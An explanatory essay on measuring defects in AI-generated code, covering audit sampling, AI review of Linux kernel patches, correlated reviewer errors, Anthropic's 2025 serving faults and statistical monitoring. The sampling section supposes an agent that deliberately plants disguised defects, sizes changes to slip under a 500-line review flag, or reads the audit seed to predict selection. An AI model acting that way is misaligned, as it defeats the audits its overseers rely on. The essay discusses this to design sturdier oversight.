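The remedy is to check every alarm again. A second check that wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms would cut the 10,000 to about 100, and a third like it would leave about one. This assumes that the checks err independently, which is doubtful if the same model does them all. A different kind of evidence is better, ideally a test that fails because of the alleged defect. Leith needed a second check for the analysis of coding errors. Claude had sometimes broken code on purpose to see whether a test would catch it, and in the logs this looked just like a real bug and its repair. An AI sorted the cases, then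 a human checked every case it had labelled a defect and found two mistakes.

Second checks also reject some real defects. If the first reviewer catches 80% of defects and the second check confirms 90% of those, the combined catch rate is 72%. If the second check rejects every alarm in an audit of 3,000 changes, the upper bound on the defect rate is then 3/(0.72 × 3,000), or 0.14%.

Current AI review tools seem to produce many unhelpful comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and that developers closed without merging. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the comments gave the developer anything to act on. Abandoned pull requests may have attracted worse comments than usual, and an unhelpful comment isn't always a false alarm. Even so, a team that counted every AI comment as a defect would get a meaningless defect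 rate.

### Sampling risky changes more heavily

Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 changes affect logins, payments or encryption, where a defect can do more damage. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of them. If all 150 are clean, the upper bound on this group's defect rate is about 1.9%, or 97 defective changes.

A stratified audit could instead draw 1,500 changes from the 5,000 risky ones and 1,500 from the other 95,000. With a reviewer who catches everything and finds nothing, the two designs compare as follows:

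| | Plain random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for the risky changes | 1.9% | 0.16% |
| Upper bound for the whole batch | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| Chance of drawing one particular risky change | 3% | 30% |
| Chance of drawing one particular other change | 3% | 1.6% |

For the same amount of reading, the bound on the risky group is about twelve times tighter and the bound on the whole batch is about twice as loose. This is worthwhile if a defect in the payment code would do far more harm than one elsewhere. The team could also read all 5,000 risky changes, and it would then miss only the defects there that the reviewer fails to catch.

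Stratified results need reweighting to give a single defect rate for the batch. Suppose the auditor finds six defects among the 1,500 risky changes and one among the 1,500 others. The pooled rate is 7/3,000, or 0.23%, which is far too high because half the sample came from a group that makes up 5% of the batch. Weighting each group by its share of the batch gives 0.05 × 0.4% + 0.95 × 0.067%, or 0.083%. Likewise, pooling the rows of Leith's table would give an accuracy of 90.8% for the sample, but not for all 6,818 components.

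### Reading whatever looks important

Many teams have no sampling plan and instead review the changes that seem to need it. This often finds defects faster. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which agent pull requests would take up the most reviewer attention, using simple features such as the size of the change and the types of file it touched. The top 20% of the model's ranking contained 69% of the pull requests that later drew the most reviews and comments.

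If defects followed the same pattern, reading that fifth would find about 3.5 times as many as reading a random fifth. Nobody has shown that they do, because the model predicts effort, not defects. Dao and colleagues inspected the cases the model missed and found small pull requests that looked safe but stalled when a reviewer asked for changes. The login defect from the first section is a single short line in a small function, so a ranking by size would put it near the bottom.

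A team that reads only the changes it picks also learns nothing about the ones it leaves out. Suppose it reads the 20,000 largest of 100,000 changes and repairs every defect in them. The other 80,000 had no chance of selection, so the team cannot use its picks to bound their defect rate, however many it reads. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a tianpan.co blog post, similarly points out that a team without a random sample has no measurement that would show the defect rate doubling next month.

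Projects already seem to choose which changes to review by apparent risk. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of the agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping review of tests is risky even though test code doesn't run in the finished product, because tests are used to check everything else the agent writes, and a wrong one can let defects through for years. Eight of the 15 errors that Leith found were in tests.

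A team can combine the two methods by reading the 20,000 changes that worry it most and 1,000 chosen at random from the remaining 80,000. If those 1,000 are clean, at most about 0.3% of the 80,000 are defective. If they contain many defects, the team needs to revise its idea of what looks risky.

### Drawing the sample after the work is finished

All these bounds hold only if a change's chance of selection does not depend on whether it is defective. The safest way to ensure this is to draw the sample after the batch is complete and frozen.

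Selecting changes in advance can distort an audit even when nobody intends to cheat. Developers who know a change will be audited may give the agent clearer instructions or run more tests, so the audited changes turn out better than the rest. A fixed schedule can also distort the audit. If the auditor always reads the first 30 changes of the day while the agents do their hardest jobs overnight, the sample will contain too few hard jobs.

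Drawing the sample after the work is finished matters more if an attacker who has tampered with an agent, or the agent itself, might plant a defect on purpose. Anyone who knows the selection rule in advance can tell where to hide the defect. Dao and colleagues recommend flagging changes that add more than 500 lines, which is reasonable for managing workload, but an attacker or agent could keep the change to 499. With a random draw after the work is finished, each of the 100,000 changes has the same 3% chance of selection, and the author can no longer alter any of them.

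The draw also has to be unpredictable. Random number generators in software start from a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If the audit script and its seed are in a repository that the agents can read, an agent could work out the selection beforehand. Rolling dice after the batch is frozen avoids this, but the company must then either hold the changes back until the audit is over or accept that defective code may already be in use.

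The protection works best against a plan that needs many defective changes. Someone who plants 100 runs a 95% risk that at least one ends up in the sample. But the reviewer must also recognise the defect, and a person or agent who plants one can disguise it, unlike someone who makes an accidental mistake. If the disguise lowers the catch rate to 10%, the risk of discovery for 100 planted defects falls to 26%, and it takes about 1,000 to bring the risk back to 95%. If the plan needs only one disguised defect, the risk is 0.3%.

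## AI review of every Linux kernel patch

If one of 100,000 changes is harmful, a random audit of 3,000 has a 97% chance of not including it. An AI reviewer can read all 100,000. Since March 2026, an AI system called Sashiko has been reading every patch, or proposed change, that developers email to the Linux kernel's main mailing list.

### The case for reading everything

A reviewer who reads all 100,000 changes and catches half of all defects has a 50% chance of finding a single disastrous defect, compared with 3% for the audit. That chance doesn't depend on how rarely the defect would cause a failure, and an attacker can't rely on a change going unread.

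A clean result could also put a tighter limit on the number of defective changes. Suppose the reviewer reads all 100,000 changes and every alarm turns out to be false. If *D* changes were defective and the reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would miss all of them with probability 0.5ᴰ. That probability falls below 5% when *D* reaches 5, so at 95% confidence the batch would contain at most four defective changes, compared with 98 after a clean audit of 3,000. The limit doesn't cover kinds of defects that the reviewer can't detect.

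The cost of AI review is modest. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) shows a review of one patch that used about 1.8 million input tokens (word fragments), which would cost about $3.60 at an assumed price of $2 per million. A 20-minute review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour would cost about $33. For 100,000 patches, the totals would be $360,000 for AI and $3.3 million for engineers. AI reviews in which the model reads little besides the change itself cost far less, at a cent or less each for two of the models tested in Kumar, Bararia and Raj's *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026).

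### How Sashiko works

Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced the system, Sashiko, in a message to the kernel mailing list. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) explained that Google pays for the computing and that the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, owns the code, which anyone may use. At launch, Sashiko ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It builds on instructions that the developer Chris Mason had written for AI reviewers of kernel code.

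Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the project's own documentation, lists 11 stages. In the first seven, the model examines the patch for different kinds of trouble:

- whether the change makes sense as a whole
- whether the code does what its description claims
- errors in the flow of execution
- memory leaks and similar mistakes
- locking and timing
- security
- the handling of hardware

The model then merges duplicate concerns, drops those that a closer look at the code contradicts, checks and grades the rest, and writes a reply in the style of the mailing list. The stages imitate a team of specialists, but the same model performs all of them. Its output varies between runs, so a second run on the same patch may find a bug that the first missed, or miss one that the first found.

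Kernel patches are a mix of human and AI work. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers decided in October 2026 to stop requiring a label on patches written with AI help. This will make it harder to measure Sashiko's performance on AI-written code separately.

### Half of the bugs that people had missed

When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced it. Sashiko's developers took the 1,000 most recent commits with such a line, without filtering them, and tested whether Sashiko could find the bugs in the original changes. It found 53.6% of them, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. A couple of months before the launch, the figure was in the low 30s. Gushchin credits the rise to better models, instructions and review stages.

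Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. Some, such as performance problems and complicated build failures, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, so a reviewer of this kind is unlikely to catch every bug.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The documentation puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, with most of them in a grey area. This is presumably the share of Sashiko's findings that are wrong, not the share of sound patches it wrongly flags. Suppose 400 of 10,000 patches are defective and Sashiko catches 214 of them. If a fifth of all its findings are wrong, there are about 54 false alarms, or one for every 180 sound patches. At that rate, a million patches with one defect among them would produce about 5,600 false alarms, and Sashiko would have about an even chance of catching the defect.

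A convincing false alarm can also lead a developer to break sound code, as a reader called iabervon pointed out on LWN, a Linux news site. If one false alarm in ten did so, the 54 false alarms would add about five defects while Sashiko caught 214, and the 5,600 would add 560 while it caught half of one. Paf (2026), a Sashiko user, replied in *False positive identification rate* that this concern seemed overblown. Paf had never seen Sashiko firmly call something a bug and be wrong, although its less certain remarks were of lower quality.

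Kernel developers disagreed about how much authority to give the system. *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to the system's comments. Lorenzo Stoakes and others who help maintain that code objected.

### Defects that nobody has found yet

The test can include only defects that somebody has already found and repaired, and people find frequent failures sooner than rare ones. Suppose a set of patches contains 1,000 defects that often cause failures and 1,000 that rarely do. After a few years, developers have found 900 of the frequent ones and 50 of the rare ones. If Sashiko catches 55% of the frequent defects and 20% of the rare ones, it catches 53% of the 950 known defects but 37.5% of all 2,000.

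A low trigger rate alone doesn't make a mistake harder to spot in the code, so the real gap may be much smaller. But a rare defect stays unknown for years only if everyone who reads the code misses it, which suggests that the undiscovered ones are subtler than average. There is also a bias in the other direction, because human reviewers had already removed the mistakes they could see, and Sashiko might catch more than half of those.

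The result also depends on what counts as catching a bug. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test called SecPRBench. It contains 265 real changes that each introduced a security flaw into one of nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of them, the researchers ran an attack that worked on the code after the change, but not before it or after the repair. A reviewer gets credit only for explaining the actual cause. Eight current models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model raised a concern about a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. If any concern about the right file counted, a catch rate of 50% would become 84%.

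### Ten reviewers and a thousandfold reduction

If a reviewer catches a fraction *s* of defects, and developers fix each defect it catches without adding another, the remaining error rate is the original rate times 1 − *s*. With *k* independent reviewers that each catch this fraction, it is the original rate times (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Ten such reviewers, each catching half of all defects, would reduce the rate by a factor of 1,024.

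Now suppose that half of the defects are easy, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer catches 10%. The average catch rate is still 50%. Starting from 41,000 defective changes in a million, the rate of verified repairs for AI agents' pull requests in 2025, the results are very different:

| Number of reviewers | Defective changes per million if every defect is equally hard | Defective changes per million if half are easy and half are hard |
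|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,500 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 10,250 | 16,800 |
| 5 | 1,280 | 12,100 |
| 10 | 40 | 7,150 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 2,490 |

After two or three reviewers, almost all the remaining defects are hard to find, so ten reviewers reduce the rate by a factor of less than six. The reviewers in this example don't copy each other or know what the others found. They miss the same defects because those defects are hard for all of them, as happened with the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs.

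Real AI reviewers show the same pattern. Of the eight models tested on SecPRBench, the best four each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If the models' errors were independent, all eight would miss about one flaw in 1,200, even if the other four were all as poor as the worst model. That would be about 0.2 of the 265 flaws, but all eight missed 23. Nearly all the models found the easy flaws. Of the flaws that few other models found, the best four each found about half, and the other four each found at most a fifth.

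Repeated readings by one model help even less. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested AI review on 110 short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading by an OpenAI model caught 10.7% of them on average. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if their misses were independent, but they caught 30.0%. They also wrongly blocked 16.0% of 150 correct functions. Forty readings by models from six families all missed the same 32 of the 110 defective functions.

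For 25 of those 32, two AI raters judged that the specification did not settle what the function should do in the case the hidden tests checked. In such cases, another reviewer with the same specification, however capable, cannot determine whether the code is correct. Other misses depended on the instructions. When Dong added one sentence telling the model to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective functions on one reading, up from 10.

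Better models may still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Tests outside programming also found shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typical for people. By the formula for families of related tests, three such forecasts count as about 1.2 independent ones.

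A different model can still find flaws that the first one misses. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes an experiment in which Echo, a security company, ran three models on three popular libraries. Of the 121 findings, 100 were each reported by a single model, 20 by two and one by all three. SRLabs' *beyond fable* likewise found that adding a second model widened coverage, even when that model was much smaller. Both cases involved searching whole codebases, where models can differ simply because they look in different places. One of Echo's models missed a flaw because it never opened the file that contained it. Models reviewing the same short patch have less room to differ in this way.

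Kernel developer Jakub Kicinski said in August 2026 that reviewers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings. If they keep only the findings that several models agree on, they will also discard some real defects. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of all defects catch 75% between them, but agree on only 25%.

### Planting known defects

Planting defects is one way to measure a reviewer's catch rate, and it can also show roughly how many real defects remain. Suppose a team plants 100 defects in a batch of changes, and the reviewer finds 60 of them along with 30 real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the 30 it found are about 60% of the real defects, so the batch had about 50 and about 20 remain. With only 100 planted defects, the estimated total ranges from about 43 to 60. The team must remove all the planted defects before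 release.

But if real defects are harder to find and the reviewer catches only 30% of them, the batch had 100 defects, and 70 remain. Kumar and colleagues tested five models on 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real bug-fixing pull requests. They scored each model from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of findings that are correct. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

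Part of that collapse may come from the scoring, because a script labelled the real bugs by counting each block of lines the fix removed or changed as a bug. The real changes were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with five. Even so, a catch rate measured on one-line slips in short files poorly predicts how a reviewer will do on ordinary work.

### Estimating missed defects from the overlap

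*Capture-recapture* requires no planted defects. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) credits the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch carries marks. With code, two reviewers work separately and the team compares their lists of defects.

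Suppose one reviewer finds *n*₁ defects, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists. The second reviewer found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first one's defects. If the second reviewer found the same share of all *N* defects, then *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, so

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

An experiment in which the true total was known shows how well this works. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 150 errors that a model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, had planted in 30 texts it had written, ten of them pieces of code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. In one pair of reviews, a fresh session of the same model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives

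56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

The two reviewers had found 85 different errors between them, so this estimate implies that about 17 were left. In fact there were 65.

GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude found, or 62.5%, but only 42.7% of all 150 planted errors. These 56 errors were easier than average, so they made GPT-5.4 look more thorough than it was. Two reviews by Claude alone overlapped even more and would have given an estimate below 80 for the total. The exact counts are uncertain because a script matched the findings to the planted errors and Song could not check Claude's recorded reviews against the original output.

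The bias follows directly from the formula. Let *a* and *b* be the two reviewers' chances of catching a particular defect. With many defects, the estimate comes out at about

*N* × (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) / (average of *ab*)

If *a* and *b* tend to be high for the same defects, the average of *ab* is larger than the product of their averages, and the estimate is too low. For example, with 100 defects, half easy and half hard as in the table, each reviewer finds about 50, and 41 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 61. The reviewers have found 59 between them, so only two defects seem to be missing, but 41 are. A defect that neither reviewer can see adds nothing to *n*₁, *n*₂ or *m*, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

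With more reviewers, a team can use versions of the method that allow for differences between defects. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions in which some bugs are harder to find, some testers are better, or both. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four reviewers as the minimum for a suitable estimate. These methods use the number of defects that only one or two reviewers found to estimate how many hard ones remain. They still can't count a kind of defect that every reviewer misses, such as the 23 flaws in SecPRBench.

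False alarms instead make the estimate too high, because two reviewers seldom report the same one. If each list in Song's experiment had contained 20 more false findings that were not on the other list, the formula would have given 76 × 84 / 35, or about 182. In Echo's experiment, 13 of the 55 flaws that the models rated as high or critical did not work at all. A team therefore has to confirm the findings before comparing the lists. Even then, the result is best treated as a minimum if the reviewers read the same changes with the same instructions. An estimate of 17 remaining defects is a good reason to keep looking, but a team that stops because the estimate is two may leave more than two behind.

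## Rare faults in Claude's answers in 2025 and how monitoring finds them

Some defects get past every test and reviewer and can be found only by watching the software in use. In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models while the company's usual checks found little wrong. The faults were in the serving software, which passes requests to the models and turns their calculations into text. They did not originate in code that Claude wrote, although one of them put syntax errors into that code.

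### Three faults at once

The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's account of the faults, put the initial share of misdirected requests at about 0.8% (McAllister, 2025). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which divides traffic among servers, made the problem much worse. The share also varied between Anthropic's own service and the Amazon and Google cloud platforms that sell access to Claude.

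| Where and when | Share of requests misrouted | Expected number in a random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% | 8 |
| Sonnet 4, worst hour on 31 August | 16% | 160 |
| Sonnet 4 on Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1.8 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | under 0.004 |

The rate in the last row is fewer than four requests in a million, close to the failure rate of the login check. A tester on that platform would have needed at least 750,000 random requests for a 95% chance of hitting the fault. The table shows the share of requests that were misrouted, and many of those may still have received good answers.

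About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even a low rate of misrouting can affect many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a user who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. As a result, some users had a run of poor answers while others had none.

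The second fault corrupted output. Claude writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. On 25 August, engineers misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, and these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

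The third was a miscompilation, the kind of error that Regehr looked for with random programs. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not affect the cloud platforms.

### How the most probable token disappeared

Before choosing a token, Claude's serving software keeps only the most probable tokens, which together make up, say, 99% of the total probability. The fault was in how the software ranked tokens to decide which to keep.

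The model calculates its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, while the TPU's processors work natively with 32 bits. To save time, the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits and left others at 16. The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so tokens with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 would tie in a 16-bit operation but not in a 32-bit one. When two operations ranked the tokens differently, the most probable token could drop out of consideration.

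Engineers had noticed a dropped token in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. The method was supposed to be inexact only about the least likely tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

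Whether the bug appeared depended on the model's configuration and on the batch size, the number of requests that the chip processed together. The same prompt could therefore succeed in one request and fail in the next. The bug also depended on which operations ran around it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was no longer much slower.

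### Why the usual checks missed them

Anthropic checked new versions with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and released changes to a small group first. Willison (2025), in *17th September 2025*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". For example, if a syntax error produces an error message, the model can correct the line and still pass the task.

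A benchmark score might reflect little of the damage a fault does. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault affects 0.8% of answers and ruins a quarter of those, while the model recovers in the rest. The score would fall by 0.2 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks that the model normally passes 70% of the time, chance alone moves the score by about 1.4 points.

A small first release can't help much if a later change elsewhere makes the fault worse, as the load-balancing change did and shifted traffic did in the Microsoft outage. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its systems. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

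Privacy rules slowed the investigation further by limiting when engineers could look at customers' conversations, especially those the customers hadn't submitted as feedback. The examples that did reach Anthropic came largely from users, whom the company thanked in its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

Not everyone accepted that the faults were so hard to test for. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic tests of single parts of a program. This criticism seems fair for the routing error, since it is easy to check whether a request reached the right kind of server. The compiler bug was harder to test for, because a test could have compared the approximate ranking with an exact one but would also have needed the right batch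 sizes and configurations.

### The new checks and what came after them

Anthropic added deployment tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also decided to build better tools for investigating user reports and to run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, where they can catch routing errors.

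Later serving faults were shorter than the 2025 routing error, which lasted 30 days before the first fix. *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025), IsDown's copy of an Anthropic status notice, describes a fault that affected a small fraction of outputs for about 20 hours in November 2025. According to *Incident History*, some structured outputs, which must follow a format set by the developer, had reduced quality for about ten hours in April 2026. Neither notice mentions how the fault was detected, so it is unclear whether the new checks led to the improvement.

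The results were less encouraging in March and April 2026, when users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products, chiefly Claude Code. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the serving systems were unaffected, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the products reproduced the problems.

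One change deliberately reduced how long the model thinks by default. Another was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a defect caused it to keep clearing the reasoning at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The defect passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It stayed in use for 15 days, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic later ran its own AI reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the defect when given the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

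The third change was an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing showed no drop in any evaluation Anthropic ran, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. It has since promised to run broader evaluations on such changes, release changes more gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

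### Counting failures in all the traffic

A service with millions of users can count failures in the requests it already handles, whereas a benchmark has to send its own. Suppose the service answers 10 million requests a day, and one answer in a million normally goes wrong in a way a program can recognise, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. That makes about ten failures a day. If a fault then raises the rate to one in 100,000, the count rises to about 100 a day.

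| | Failures seen per day before | Failures seen per day after |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector on all requests | 10 | 100 |
| Graders reading a random 1,000 requests | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The detector's count rises from about 10 to about 100 on the first day. The graders would wait 100 days on average to see one failure, and in that time the service would have produced 10,000. They would need 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To have the same chance on the first day, they would have to read 300,000 answers.

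A detector that reports only a daily total also reduces the privacy problem, because nobody has to read a conversation to count it.

### A control chart for daily counts

Ten failures a day is an average, and chance will produce days with 6 or 15. A *control chart*, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, sets a limit on how far a count may stray before someone investigates. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the mean:

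10 + 3√10 ≈ 19.5

The alarm goes off at 20 failures in a day. On an ordinary day, the chance of 20 or more is 0.35%, so a false alarm happens about once every 290 days. When the average rises to 100 failures a day, the count reaches 20 in about five hours.

Smaller rises take longer to detect. If the average goes from 10 to 15, each day has only a 12.5% chance of reaching 20, so the alarm takes eight days on average. Raising the limit to 25 reduces false alarms to one in 58 years, but increases the average delay for the same rise to 89 days.

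If a company had 300 charts for different models, platforms and kinds of failure, each averaging ten failures a day, the lower limit would produce about one false alarm every day, even though each chart would produce only one in 290 days.

Separate charts are still useful because a total can hide a local fault. Suppose one platform carries 5% of the traffic and its failures increase from 0.5 to 5 a day. The overall average rises only from 10 to 14.5, and the chart with a limit of 20 takes about ten days to signal the increase. A chart for that platform alone, with a limit of five, takes about two days and gives a false alarm only once in 16 years.

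*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 model endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests, over more than four months. Each check recorded a model's probabilities for a single token and compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24, for a total of more than 4,500 comparisons a day. If the results followed a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations would produce about six false alarms a day.

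The researchers set the limit at 12 standard deviations above the running mean and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't establish how many were real, and the two providers whose replies they report, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not share details. The method also detects any change to the model, even a harmless one, so an alarm is not evidence of a failure. Outside customers also have to pay for every query, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats cost as a third quantity to minimise, alongside false alarms and missed changes.

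### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

A control chart of this kind tests each day separately. Eight days in a row with about 15 failures each would be very unlikely if the average were 10, but no single day would set off the alarm. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, combines the evidence from successive days.

To build one, the team picks a rise that it wants to detect, here from 10 to 15 failures a day. By the Poisson formula, a day with *x* failures is

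1.5ˣ × e⁻⁵

times as likely at an average of 15 as at an average of 10. Taking logarithms gives 0.405*x* − 5, and dividing by 0.405 gives *x* − 12.33. A count above 12.33 is therefore evidence for the higher rate, and a count below it is evidence for the normal one. Each day the chart updates a running total *S*:

*S* today = the larger of 0 and (*S* yesterday + *x* − 12.33)

The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a threshold, say 25. Suppose a fault begins and the daily failure counts over the next eight days are 14, 17, 13, 19, 12, 16, 18 and 15. The values of *S* are then 1.7, 6.3, 7.0, 13.7, 13.3, 17.0, 22.7 and 25.3, so the alarm goes off on the eighth day. The control chart would not have raised an alarm, because no count reached 20.

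The average time to an alarm compares as follows. The first row gives the time between false alarms.

| True average per day | Control chart, limit 20 | Control chart, limit 25 | CUSUM, threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (normal) | 290 days | 58 years | at least 69 years |
| 12 | 47 days | 4 years | 130 days |
| 15 | 8 days | 89 days | 10 days |
| 20 | 2 days | 6 days | 4 days |
| 100 | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |

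The CUSUM detects a rise to 15 about nine times faster than the chart with a limit of 25, with false alarms at least as rare. It offers no advantage for the tenfold rise in the original example, because any reasonable chart detects that within a day. A lower threshold would shorten the delays but cause more false alarms.

The calculations assume that failures are independent, but sticky routing can cause several in the same conversation. If failures came in groups of five per conversation, an average of ten a day would mean two affected conversations. A day with at least four would reach the control chart's limit of 20, which would happen about once a week even if nothing was wrong. Counting affected conversations instead of affected answers largely solves this problem. The team should also adjust the expected count for traffic volume, so that a busy day isn't mistaken for a fault.

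### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Ordinary significance tests assume that someone collects a fixed amount of data and tests it once, but a monitoring system tests repeatedly as data comes in. If a team tests a growing set of normal data at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

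Marginlab, an outside company that tracks the quality of Claude Code, runs 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about 13.8% with 50 cases, 4.8% with 350 or 2.3% with 1,400. Detecting a 3% fall, like the one Anthropic's broader evaluations found, would therefore take more than a week of data, but the instruction that caused it was in use for four days. Anyone who checks the daily result at the 5% level should also expect about 18 false alarms a year.

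*Sequential tests*, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allow continuous checking. For the service with 10 million requests a day, a sequential test can compare two possibilities, a normal rate of 10 failures a day and a faulty rate of 100. It tracks how many times more likely the record so far is at the faulty rate than at the normal one. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, and each hour divides it by about 43 (e^(90/24)).

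If the true average is 10 a day, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and its expected value stays at 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts, because otherwise the expected amount would be more than $1. So if the team raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if they check every second for years. Three failures in the first hour would bring the ratio to about 24. If the fault is there from the beginning, the alarm comes in less than an hour on average.

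This test works well for a new release, where any fault would start when the test does, and a team can run it during each stage of a rollout. It is slow to detect a fault that appears later, because the ratio gets very close to zero while things are normal. After 30 normal days, a fault that starts on day 31 would take about two weeks to raise the ratio to 20.

The CUSUM chart avoids this delay by never letting *S* fall below zero, in effect restarting the sequential test whenever the evidence favours the normal rate. With repeated restarts, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Instead, the average time to a false alarm is at least the likelihood ratio at the threshold. In the earlier example that ratio is 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000, which gives the figure of 69 years.

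### Detectors that recognise only some failures

The detector in these examples is a partial oracle, meaning that it recognises only some kinds of failure. A program can check whether generated code has valid syntax or whether a request went to the right server. Outright errors are the easiest to detect, because a failed request returns an error code. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that in June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the company had posted a notice by 17:29. In another outage, described in Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), the notice came seven minutes after the errors began.

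A detector that misses many corrupted answers can still reveal a change in how often they occur. If the number of corrupted answers rose from 10 to 100, a detector that catches half of them would count 5 and then 50, which is still an obvious rise.

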